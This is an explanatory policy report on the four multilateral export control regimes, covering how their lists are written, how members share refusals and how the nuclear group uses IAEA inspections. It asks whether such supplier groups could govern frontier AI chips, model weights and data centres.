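# Export control regimes among like-minded states as a model for governing frontier AI

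## What export control regimes are and why AI is compared with them

Export controls require a company to get its government's permission, called an export licence, before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments require licences for weapons, and many also require them for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. A flow-forming machine, for example, shapes metal tubes for ordinary industry but can also make rotors for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, a summary of European Union law, counts software and technology as dual-use items alongside physical goods.

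A control of this kind does little if a buyer refused by one country can order the same machine from another. Since the 1970s the states that supply sensitive items have coordinated their controls through four informal groups, known as the multilateral export control regimes: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement. Their members agree on lists of sensitive items, and each member applies the lists under its own law. Some writers on AI governance think a similar approach could work for frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable AI models, because these models depend on hardware that very few companies can make.

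### Licences, sanctions and treaties

An exporter first checks the control list, a technical catalogue of items that need a licence. If the product is listed, the exporter applies to a national licensing office and states who the buyer is and how the buyer will use it. Officials then approve or refuse the application. Most systems also have a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows, or hears from the government, that the end use is dangerous.

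Sanctions also stop shipments, but Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) distinguished them from export controls by target and purpose in June 2026. Export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and are meant to keep dangerous items from spreading. The missile regime's guidelines, for instance, do not distinguish between exports to members and non-members. Sanctions target one state or end user and are meant to change its behaviour.

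In practice, the export controls that matter most for AI already depart from the regimes' country-neutral approach. Since 2018 the United States has used export controls to keep advanced semiconductors from China in particular, partly for military reasons and partly to preserve its own technological lead. SIPRI notes that the Trump administration has also used them as leverage in trade talks.

Unlike export control regimes, arms control treaties can provide for on-site inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention is legally binding and has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In May 2026 the OPCW's head reported a significant discovery of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment in Syria, which the Australia Group (2026) welcomed at its plenary the following month. No export control regime could have made that discovery itself. The MTCR states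 that it has no regime-wide compliance or verification provisions. When questions arise about a member's conduct, the governments concerned discuss them with each other.

The nuclear regime comes closest to combining the two approaches. Exporting anything on its first list, the Trigger List, triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Since 1992 suppliers have asked states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities before any significant new export, according to the group's own account in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). But the inspectors belong to the treaty system, and under this condition they inspect the buyer. The group has no inspectors of its own to check how suppliers license exports.

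United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) legally obliges all states to maintain controls, including on exports, against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. The regimes' lists provide detail on what such controls might cover.

### The four regimes

| Regime | Founding year and trigger | Scope | Participants | Russia | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
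| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear test | Nuclear material and equipment, and related dual-use items | 48 governments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia Group | 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons made partly with legally traded materials | Chemicals, biological agents and equipment usable for chemical or biological weapons | 42 countries and the EU | No | No | Yes |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987, over the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons | Missiles, drones and related technology | 35 countries | Yes | No | Yes |
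| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996, to replace the Cold War committee CoCom | Conventional arms and related dual-use items | 42 countries | Yes | No | Yes |

The Australia Group's origins show why separate national controls were not enough. United Nations investigators found in early 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, and several countries responded by restricting exports of the relevant chemicals. According to the Australia Group's *History*, the national rules did not match, and buyers soon tried to get round them. Australia proposed a meeting to harmonise the rules, which 15 countries and the European Commission attended in Brussels in June 1985.

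By the early 1990s, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had evidence that a state inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to build items that were on the group's control list. In 1992 the group added a second list for dual-use goods. Anyone who drafts controls on AI hardware faces the same problem, because a rule that covers only finished chips leaves a buyer free to import the machines that make them.

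According to Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes*, India's nuclear test prompted the founding of the NSG. India is still outside that group, though it belongs to the other three regimes. China joined the NSG in 2004 and blocked India's application in 2016. China applied to the other three regimes in the 2000s but was not admitted, because existing members distrusted its record on proliferation.

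These quarrels reflect a choice that every supplier group has to make. *Multilateral export controls*, a paper from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, contrasts a small group of like-minded states with a group open to every relevant supplier. The Australia Group, which is of the like-minded kind, has never admitted Russia or China. The paper judges it more efficient for that reason, but two large chemical producers remain outside its rules. The NSG includes both countries, which makes its politics harder. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and most EU states belong to all four regimes and form what the paper calls a hard core of like-minded states.

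Countries outside that core complain that the regimes work like a cartel and hold back trade with poorer states. China took this complaint to the United Nations General Assembly, where 88 states voted in 2022 for a resolution that criticised undue restrictions on peaceful exports. Russia and South Africa voted for it, although each belongs to three of the regimes. The Elcano paper considers the cartel charge unfair, but the vote is still a fair indication of how little authority a closed group has with the states it leaves out.

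### From CoCom to Wassenaar

Wassenaar's predecessor, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), was much stricter. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to restrict Western trade with the Soviet bloc. It grew to 17 members, which were Japan, Australia and every NATO state except Iceland. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson, 1999) describes a staff of about 20 in an annex of the US embassy in Paris, with weekly consultations.

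CoCom had no treaty either, and it too relied on its members' national laws. It kept three lists, for atomic energy, munitions and industrial goods, and any change to them needed unanimity. A member that wanted to ship a listed item to a proscribed country had to notify the others in advance and get them all to agree. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006) notes that any member could therefore veto another's export, and that the United States was the member most likely to do so.

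CoCom did not last long after the Soviet Union collapsed. Lipson points to worries about national competitiveness, resentment of American dominance, and a view in Washington that the embargo was now holding back market reform in Russia. But the 1991 Gulf War had revealed how advanced Iraq's weapons programmes were, and governments still wanted some form of coordination. In November 1993 they agreed to close CoCom, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Its replacement was not ready for more than two years, an interval some people called "NoCom".

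Much of the delay concerned Russia. The United States did not want to admit a country that was selling submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft to Iran. European governments thought that an arrangement without Russia would be neither effective nor legitimate. The United States relented in June 1995, after Russia agreed to sign no new arms contracts with Iran. The Wassenaar Arrangement began in July 1996 with 33 founding states, including several former CoCom targets.

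To widen the membership, states gave up the veto over each other's sales and the duty to give notice before a sale. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page describes each decision to transfer or deny an item as the "sole responsibility" of the state concerned, a principle known as national discretion. A member may now approve an export that another member has refused, and for the more sensitive dual-use items it must notify the others after issuing the licence.

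Members still need consensus to add an item to the control lists, so any one of them can block an addition, as Russia has done since 2022. They cannot veto each other's exports of items already listed. This combination is awkward for a technology that changes every few months.

Lipson thought critics in the 1990s went too far in dismissing Wassenaar as little more than a register of arms sales, since members also undertake to deny exports to regions of concern and to consult each other about many items. His larger argument was that regular contact between licensing officials spreads competence and shared norms, particularly to states with weak systems. That is plausible, but the process is slow and depends on officials who want to learn from one another.

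The result is a hybrid model in which members write common lists and guidelines, much as the parties to a treaty might, but law, licensing and enforcement remain national. Membership is selective, and the commitments are political, so a government that ignores them does not break a treaty or face international inspectors. The NSG takes no collective decisions on licence applications. It has no formal secretariat or general budget, and Japan's mission in Vienna looks after its documents. Wassenaar has a small secretariat, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement* notes that the regime has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance.

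Export control regimes are good at spreading a standard. The EU builds its dual-use law on the regimes' lists, and many non-members copy them. Speaking as head of Wassenaar's secretariat, Molnár (2026) called its lists a public good in *General Debate Statement* and counted 45 partner countries in its outreach programme. Albania and Montenegro declared in 2025 that they would follow the Australia Group's rules without joining. But copying a list takes little effort and is weak evidence that a state enforces it. The NSG, for example, does not verify the declarations of states that promise to follow its guidelines.

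### Chips, weights and the nuclear comparison

Wassenaar's dual-use list already has categories for electronics, computers and telecommunications, so some of the hardware behind AI falls within the regimes' scope. The idea of governing frontier AI through its suppliers goes further and rests on how companies build and sell these models.

Developers train a model by running an enormous calculation over text and other data, gradually adjusting billions of numbers until the model performs well. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Training a frontier model takes months on thousands of advanced AI chips, linked together in a data centre. Making these chips requires highly specialised machines, known as chipmaking equipment. Most users send requests to the model over the internet and get answers back, while the weights stay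 in the data centre. Customers can also rent the chips over the internet from a cloud computing company.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) bases its comparison of AI with nuclear technology on hardware. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. With fewer manufacturers involved, suppliers of AI hardware should find it easier to coordinate than nuclear suppliers did.

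Computing power is also easy to count and, at the scale needed to train frontier models, hard to hide. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. Belfield estimated that another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030 and would need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Only the richest companies could pay for that, so governments could concentrate on five or ten of them. Belfield's designs go beyond a supplier group by adding international inspections and offering access to chips as the reward for accepting them.

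Even when only a few firms make a technology, the regimes may not include the governments needed to control it. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced AI chips, but Taiwan belongs to none of the four regimes. In December 1994, the states negotiating the Wassenaar Arrangement named Taiwan, South Korea and the Baltic states as possible members, and all but Taiwan eventually joined.

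The comparison is much weaker for model weights. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can inspect, whereas weights are a file that a thief can copy without taking the original. Belfield treats weights mainly as something that companies must guard. In 2024 he judged that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company can probably keep out criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Export law does cover software and technology, and the NSG finished revising its guidance on intangible transfers in 2025. But a licence requirement does not stop thieves, because they will not apply for a licence.

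Access over the internet fits the traditional export control model even less well, because a foreign user can benefit from the chips and the weights without importing either. As Belfield states, the hardware argument also assumes that the most capable models will continue to need huge concentrations of computing power. If developers could train them with far less, or across many scattered sites, controlling the supply of chips would give governments much less control over AI.

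## How a shared control list is written and becomes national law

An entry on a shared control list begins as one government's proposal and has no legal force until members write it into their own law. Wassenaar changes its lists more often than the other regimes and has the most developed procedure for doing so. Evans described that procedure step by step in *Revising export control lists* (2014), drawing partly on conversations with delegates.

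### From proposal to licence

The idea for a change can come from almost anyone who uses the list. A licensing officer may notice that companies keep misreading an entry, or a defence ministry may find that no entry covers a new technology. Companies tend to ask for items to be removed, often because foreign competitors can sell the same product without a licence.

Only a government can propose a change to the list, using a form with thirteen parts. The government must give the current and proposed wording, a technical justification, and any consequences for other entries. In a 2007 proposal on fibre lasers, for example, the justification was that these lasers had become small and efficient enough to run on batteries, so someone could build a portable weapon to dazzle soldiers.

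Governments upload their proposals to a secure system in early March, and the secretariat compiles a history of earlier changes to the part of the list each one would change. The Experts Group, made up of technical specialists from the member states, then holds two formal sessions of about two weeks each, with informal talks in between. It handles roughly 60 proposals in an average year. Delegates agree on some quickly and send the harder ones to smaller working groups. At the end of the first session, a poll records each state's position on every proposal, so sponsors know whom they still have to persuade over the summer.

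Industry specialists can attend only as part of a national delegation, and they must represent that state's interests. When Evans was writing, the United States, Britain and Russia typically sent ten or more delegates, while Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta rarely sent any. A few large delegations therefore probably shape much of the text that all 42 members adopt.

Text that survives goes to the Plenary, a two-day meeting in December that decides by consensus. The experts try to settle political disputes beforehand so that no government has to explain an objection there, but they don't always succeed. According to Evans, several states have blocked every change in a given year to make a point about an unrelated issue. A sponsor can resubmit a failed proposal, but under an unwritten rule must withdraw and rewrite it after three years.

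Wassenaar then publishes the new list, and members adopt it into law at different speeds. Countries whose law refers directly to the Wassenaar list can apply a change at once. Others have to translate it or fit it into a different structure, which can take almost a year. The current edition, on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page, includes the changes members agreed in December 2025. The European Commission updated the EU list to match in September 2026, nine months later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

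Britain now amends its lists separately. According to the official notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026), the government laid new regulations before Parliament on 3 November 2026, due to take effect on 1 December. The UK government's *UK export control list* (2025) marks entries with a letter for their origin, such as W for Wassenaar and A for the Australia Group, which makes the regimes' work easy to trace in British law.

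A control list entry takes at least a year, and often much longer, to go from proposal to national law, and it doesn't affect exporters until then. A licensing officer then compares the exporter's product with the wording of the entry, and customs officers may have to make the same judgement at the border. This is hard enough that the United States writes handbooks to help. The cover of the US government's *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook Volume II* (2024) has photographs of items including a fermenter and a spray dryer.

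Members can differ even on the status of the list. Evans reported in 2014 that Russia and Ukraine regarded Wassenaar's dual-use list as a reference list rather than a control list.

### Wassenaar's criteria for listing an item

Members first adopted the selection criteria in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018) reprinted them in a compilation of its best-practice documents. Under the basic test, an item belongs on the dual-use list if it is a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. In December 2025 members removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and light systems because they no longer saw any military significance in them, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

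This test fits some worries about frontier AI better than others. A government could argue that a model helps design weapons or plan operations. It would have more trouble justifying a listing on the grounds that criminals might misuse the model or that its developers might lose control of it.

Members evaluate each item against four further criteria, starting with its availability outside the membership. If a non-member sells an equivalent product, a control costs members sales without keeping the product from anyone. China is outside Wassenaar, so the case for listing an item weakens as Chinese industry catches up.

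Members must also be able to effectively control exports of the item. That is harder for software than for bulky equipment, but every category of the dual-use list has sections for software and technology.

The requirement for a clear and objective specification has caused much of the trouble in controlling computers. Wassenaar's drafting guidelines call for measurements that industry already uses, with thresholds attached, and discourage entries that depend on what the buyer intends to do. In 1954 CoCom's list covered electronic computers other than office calculating machines. As computers spread into ordinary business, CoCom needed a narrower definition, but the definitions it tried kept failing to cover new designs. It eventually invented a measure called composite theoretical performance, counted in millions of theoretical operations per second. No company used this measure, so manufacturers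 had to run new tests to find out whether they needed a licence.

Wassenaar inherited the definition in the 1990s, when computer performance was growing almost exponentially. A change took around two years to reach national law, and performance was likely to double in that time, so delegates had to guess how fast an ordinary computer would be when the change took effect. Buyers also learned to link many modest machines into one powerful system. Evans concluded that by this point most people could interpret the entry well, but what it described no longer mattered. Members kept a control on large single purchases of hardware and focused on the software that connects machines. The performance thresholds in today's AI chip rules have the same problem.

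The remaining criterion is that an item another regime already controls should not normally go on Wassenaar's list as well, unless that regime's coverage is too narrow for Wassenaar's purposes. A tool for designing pathogens would therefore be a matter for the Australia Group first.

The text requires members to consider all four but sets no weights or pass marks. Entries have no general expiry date. Members occasionally attach a "validity note", which makes a single entry lapse after a set period, but only three such notes were active in 2012. Without one, an outdated threshold stays in place until every member agrees to change it. Automatic expiry seems a more sensible default for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

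### Intrusion software, 2013 to 2021

At the December 2013 plenary, members agreed to control certain surveillance tools, including systems for monitoring internet traffic. They also added entries on "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a device's monitoring tools or defeats its defences to extract data or run outside instructions. Reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments had created pressure for such controls.

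The entries covered the systems and programs used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. Wassenaar defines "technology" as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, so the control applied to know-how as well as finished tools.

The EU added the entries to its dual-use list at the end of 2014, about a year after the plenary. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs dual-use export controls, published a draft rule on 20 May 2015. Security researchers and technology companies objected strongly to it.

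Their main complaint was that defenders might need licences for routine work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a small program that exploits it, to prove it is real, and sends the details to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer or a collaborator was abroad, the researcher might now need a licence to send them. The same could apply within one American office, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign colleague as a "deemed export". Waiting for a licence is especially harmful when attackers are already using the flaw. Companies also worried about the tools they use to test their own networks by attacking them.

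The licensing policy in the American draft made matters worse. BIS proposed to refuse, as a rule, exports of products that included or supported exploits for previously unknown flaws, and the draft offered very few exceptions. The same Wassenaar wording had met much less public protest in Europe.

In March 2016 the US government changed its position and acknowledged that Wassenaar members would have to renegotiate the text, as NTI records. Members made only limited progress that year. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting and fixing flaws, and for "cyber incident response", as well as software that only provides authorised updates. BIS issued its rule in October 2021, with a new licence exception for many cybersecurity exports, and the rule took effect in March 2022.

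The United States took nearly eight years to adopt controls it had helped to agree in 2013. Wassenaar's consensus rule explains only part of the delay, because the renegotiation lasted less than two years and BIS then took almost four more to turn the finished text into a rule. In the meantime, European companies needed licences under the 2013 entries and American companies did not, although US encryption controls already covered many of the same products.

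The case also exposed a weakness in the criteria, because the definition looked technical and objective, as the drafting guidelines require, but described features that attack tools and defensive tools share. Evans had argued in 2014 that the people affected by an entry should help write it, and the researchers' objections support his argument. Drafters of an entry on AI models could make a similar mistake, because safety testers, like attackers, try to make models do dangerous things.

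### The Australia Group's shorter lists

The Australia Group has an easier task because it only tries to keep chemical and biological weapons from spreading. In *The Australia Group at 40*, Brockmann (2025) counts five control lists: chemicals used to make chemical weapons, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens.

When Australia Group members consider an item, they ask whether anyone has used or sought it for chemical or biological weapons, or plausibly could. They also ask whether a control would hinder proliferation and whether governments could enforce it at reasonable cost. The group's published list of factors is not exhaustive, but it omits foreign availability, which Wassenaar considers for every dual-use item. Members have also kept the chemical lists short. Of some 75 million known chemicals, they have focused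 on those that weapons programmes are known to have sought.

Many of the entries are also easier to write because they can list a chemical or virus by name, without a performance threshold that would soon be outdated. The group does adjust its entries when scientists reclassify organisms.

Evans reported in 2014 that the number of proposals ranged from none to just under a dozen a year. In the Australia Group, licensing and policy officials decide most list changes by consensus at the Implementation Meeting, usually without further approval from the annual plenary. Members can also adopt changes between meetings by a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes if nobody objects before a deadline. In 2022, members added four marine toxins and removed cholera toxin, according to Brockmann. The group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) is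 dated 12 March 2026, three months before a plenary that reported further updates to the lists.

Brockmann considers this group the most consistent of the four at reaching consensus on list changes. He adds that some observers had expected more from such like-minded members, and that the group has had no major reform in the past ten years.

National law can be slow to follow even when like-minded states agree. In November 2013 an Australia Group meeting recommended merging two lists of pathogens, and members approved the change by the silence procedure. The American rule that put it into effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of the Australia Group (AG) November 2013 Intersessional Decisions* (2015), appeared in June 2015, 19 months after the meeting.

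The Australia Group has done more to discuss AI than to add it to its control lists. A guest speaker told the 2022 plenary how people could misuse AI systems built for drug discovery. In 2024 members discussed DNA synthesis, AI and automation and revised the factors they use for listing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists Talks Enforcement* (2024). The group's June 2026 statement records a discussion of AI's benefits and risks but announces no control on AI models.

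Controls on gene synthesis have gone further because a list can describe the machines involved. The biological equipment list covers automated machines that build stretches of DNA above a set length with an error rate below a set limit. There is no equally obvious way to measure an AI model that suggests which sequence to build.

Brockmann gives several reasons why regimes are slow to list emerging technologies. The technical characteristics that would define an entry are still changing, and members may not agree on how dangerous the technology is. Governments also want to support scientific cooperation and avoid losing business. Many prefer to warn companies and universities about the risks and rely on catch-all controls until the technology stabilizes.

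### Why countries outside the regimes copy the lists

Few governments have the specialists to write their own list of hundreds of technical entries to meet Resolution 1540, but the regimes' lists are public and free to use. Wassenaar publishes its munitions list separately to help non-members, and in 2025 it briefed them on recent changes.

Copying the lists can also benefit a state. When a state applies to join Wassenaar, members consider, among other factors, whether it uses the arrangement's lists as a reference for its national controls, according to a World Trade Organization (WTO) text on the arrangement. Brockmann points to research suggesting that countries with comprehensive export controls become more trusted partners in high-technology trade, because suppliers worry less that a buyer there will pass the goods on.

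A government can go further and declare itself an adherent, publicly committing to a regime's guidelines and lists without becoming a member. The Australia Group created this status in 2014. The state notifies the chair, and members neither vote on the declaration nor verify it. Kazakhstan signed up in 2015 and was the group's only adherent for ten years, until Albania and Montenegro followed. In mid-2025 the missile regime had four adherents and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had six.

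The numbers are small because some governments see the status as second-class membership, and others believe that their existing rules on chemicals and biosafety already meet their treaty obligations. The benefits are also modest, mainly briefings, invitations and help with implementation. Adherence does not lead automatically to membership, which still requires consensus.

The number of adherents is a poor measure of how widely governments use the lists. Singapore and the Philippines have advanced control systems based on them but had not declared adherence to the Australia Group by mid-2025. Such states follow rules they had no vote on, and some non-members resent this. Evans cites the complaint that 24 of the 63 chemicals on the group's precursor list were missing from the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, so buyers faced restrictions that went beyond the treaty.

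### Catch-all controls on unlisted items

No list can name everything a weapons programme might buy, and buyers can choose products just below a threshold. Catch-all controls are meant to cover these unlisted items. The Australia Group adopted a catch-all provision in 2002, the first that any regime made public. The missile regime required its members to have catch-all controls from 2003, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a similar provision in 2004.

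Wassenaar's version, also from 2003, is fairly narrow. It covers unlisted dual-use items going to a destination under a UN or relevant regional arms embargo. The exporter needs a licence if the authorities tell them that the items are or may be intended for a military end use. An exporter who already knows of such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

Because so much depends on what exporters notice, the Wassenaar Arrangement also publishes a list of warning signs for companies. For example, a customer may order a product far more capable than the stated purpose requires, offer to pay in cash on delivery, or refuse routine installation or training.

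These controls are attractive for AI because they can cover a new technology without waiting for a plenary. They work less well when a product can serve almost any purpose. A company buying computing power for a chatbot may look much like one buying it for military research, so the seller may have no reason to suspect anything. Governments can also disagree about what counts as "military end-use", because Wassenaar lets each member define the term.

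## What members exchange in place of verification

When a company applies to export a controlled item, the licensing officer may not know that another country has already turned the same buyer away. Regime members therefore send each other denial notifications when they refuse an export. Three of the four regimes also have a no-undercut rule, which requires members to consult the government that refused a sale before approving it themselves. Members do not inspect each other's licensing, so they rely on these exchanges, along with shared intelligence and peer pressure.

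### Denial notifications and no-undercut rules

Wassenaar asks for the most detail on items in two annexes to its dual-use list, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), a government that refuses to export one of these items to a non-member should tell the other members within 30 days if possible, and within 60 at the latest. The suggested contents include the quantity, the names and addresses of the buyer and any middlemen, the stated end use and the reason for refusal, which is enough for an officer in another member state to recognise the same order.

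For the rest of the dual-use list, members report refusals only as totals, twice a year, and the suggested contents of those reports leave out the buyer's name. Twice a year they also report the sensitive items they have approved for export, by destination country and without naming customers. A member reading these reports could see that a country is buying a lot of one item, but not which company is buying it. None of this reporting covers exports between members.

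The other three regimes require members to consult before they approve a sale. Australia Group members must do so if another member has refused an "essentially identical" export and the refusal is still in force. The group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) define such an export as the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications, going to the same consignee. The missile regime has a similar rule, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted one for dual-use items in 1992.

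Wassenaar members have no duty to consult each other. A member that approves the export of a sensitive item must give notice if another member has refused an essentially identical transaction in the past three years, but the notice can arrive up to 60 days after the approval. By then the goods may have left the country, and the government that refused the sale can only complain.

| Regime and items | Notice of a refusal | Duty when another member has refused the sale |
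|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, dual-use items | Yes | Consult before approving |
| Australia Group, listed items | Yes | Consult before approving |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, listed items | Yes | Consult before approving |
| Wassenaar, Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Individual, within 30 to 60 days | Notify members within 30 to 60 days after approving |
| Wassenaar, other dual-use items | Totals, twice a year | None |

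A duty to consult is limited, because a member can listen to the objections and still issue the licence. But it lets the refusing government explain its concerns while the other can still stop the sale.

The rules also have gaps. In the Australia Group and the missile regime, they do not cover refusals under catch-all controls, which are the most likely to involve a technology too new for the lists. BIS's *Missile Technology FAQs* add that many countries take such refusals into account in practice, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group encourages members to share them. A buyer can also try again through a company with a different name. If officials quietly discourage an exporter and the exporter withdraws the application, there is no refusal to report.

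Besides export licence refusals, members discuss illicit attempts to buy controlled goods, according to Brockmann. Intelligence and enforcement officers attend the meetings alongside licensing staff. Wassenaar's suggested topics include the routes and front organisations a country uses to acquire technology, and what its weapons projects still lack. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) hold regular contact meetings in Paris and, by the regime's own account, cooperate to impede specific shipments.

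Wassenaar members treat the information they exchange as privileged diplomatic communication, so outsiders cannot measure how often a notice stops a sale. Each government also has to assume that every other member will read what it sends, so it has good reason to hold back its best intelligence.

### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group uses IAEA inspectors

The Nuclear Suppliers Group goes further than the other regimes by making nuclear supply conditional on IAEA inspections. Under its *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a supplier should send Trigger List items to a state without nuclear weapons only if that state has a safeguards agreement in force covering all its peaceful nuclear activities. The guidelines allow an exception when a transfer is essential for the safe operation of an existing safeguarded facility.

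The buyer's government must also promise not to use the items in a nuclear explosive. If its safeguards agreement ends, it must accept a new one covering what the supplier sent. If the IAEA can no longer inspect, the two governments should work out other checks, and a buyer that rejects these should return the items if the supplier asks.

Under IAEA safeguards, inspectors can check the buyer's nuclear material against its declarations, which suppliers could not do by exchanging notices, but they never check the seller. If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that a buyer has broken its safeguards obligations, the suppliers should hold an extraordinary meeting within a month to compare their policies and decide on a response. Each government, or the UN Security Council, decides whether to cut off supply.

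The conditions are lighter for dual-use items such as machine tools. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) call for a statement from the end user on how and where it will use the item, and an assurance that it will not use the item for nuclear explosives or in nuclear facilities outside safeguards. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also secure a right to approve any resale to a third country. No inspector is assigned to check these written promises. AI chips also have many ordinary uses, so they resemble machine tools more than reactor fuel.

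### The exemption for India and the reactors for Pakistan

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and do not accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The group's supply condition should therefore have kept them out of most nuclear trade. But in each case a powerful member wanted to sell to the country or to let others do so.

In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation, which required an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules. According to the group's account, published by the IAEA, members began examining the issue that year and adopted a policy statement on nuclear cooperation with India in September 2008. The statement allowed members to supply India's civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards, while India's military facilities stayed closed to inspectors.

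Changes to the guidelines need unanimous consent, so any member, large or small, could have blocked the exemption. But a small state would have had to defy the United States and India to do so. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand pressed for tighter conditions, including an end to trade if India tested another weapon. After the United States lobbied hard and India repeated its voluntary moratorium on testing, the three countries accepted a text that provided for consultations instead of an automatic end to trade.

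The sceptics got some of what they wanted. The current guidelines allow transfers of the most sensitive plants, those for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, only to parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On a plain reading, this rule excludes India. Members have also denied India and Pakistan membership because neither has joined the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

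When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it had already built one reactor at Chashma, in Pakistan's Punjab province, and agreed to build another. The group's guidelines exempt agreements made before a supplier joined, so the second reactor was allowed. Without asking for an exemption, China then supplied two more at Chashma, which it treated as covered by its earlier cooperation with Pakistan, and two larger ones near Karachi.

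The United States argued that further reactors needed an exemption like India's. The guidelines contain no procedure for settling such a dispute. Other members could question China at meetings, protest in public and limit their own nuclear trade with it, but they could not cancel its contracts or fine it. Tightening the exemption for old agreements required China's consent.

IAEA inspectors have access to the Chinese-built reactors in Pakistan because the guidelines require safeguards on supplied items even under old agreements. Pakistan's weapons programme remains uninspected, as does India's. Both countries therefore got reactors under partial safeguards, but only India had the group's approval.

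The group can fairly reply that its condition still applies to nearly every other country. By its own account, almost all the export licences its members have refused were for states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. But peer pressure worked much less well on a major supplier that had decided the sale was in its interest. A supplier group for AI would probably have the same difficulty restraining the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips.

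### End-use checks and approved data centres

That American lead also changes what members would need to tell each other. If the United States blocks a company from buying its best AI chips, the company cannot order equivalent ones from another allied country. Denial notices would be more useful for chipmaking equipment, which Dutch and Japanese companies also sell. For finished chips, the larger worry is that an approved buyer will pass them on, which a government can only discover by checking after delivery.

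The traditional verification method is an end-use check, in which officials visit the buyer to see whether the goods are there and are being used for the stated purpose. For AI chips, an inspector could compare serial numbers in a data centre with those on the licence. This would show that the chips were there on the day of the visit, but would provide little evidence of where they went afterwards or what they had computed before.

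The United States now relies on such checks for some sales to China itself. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licence applications for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's best, and began to review them case by case. Under the conditions described in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), the exporter must identify and document the users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access by third parties.

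Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can verify much of this inside China. Chips can move after import, shell companies can hide the real user, and China's policy of fusing civilian and military technology makes it hard to tell a commercial customer from a military one. A nuclear supplier can rely on international inspectors to visit the buyer, but BIS has to rely largely on the exporter's paperwork and whatever access China allows.

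BIS also has limited means to check elsewhere. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the agency has extremely constrained resources and must trace chips through many companies and countries. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

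BIS can reduce the number of places it has to check by approving data centres in advance. In 2024 it created a status for this, data centre validated end user, whose conditions include on-site reviews by American officials. Experts in a working group that Tang and Tran consulted thought it "quite doable" to require data centres abroad to have screened users, approved locations and auditable records, because the United States can attach those terms to the export.

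An approved site would give BIS a known operator and a fixed place to count chips, and its records could show who rented them. This is the closest AI equivalent to the nuclear group's safeguards condition, because the buyer accepts inspection in return for supply. But the inspectors work for the seller's government, and a host country that tolerates IAEA staff may be less willing to open its data centres to American officials.

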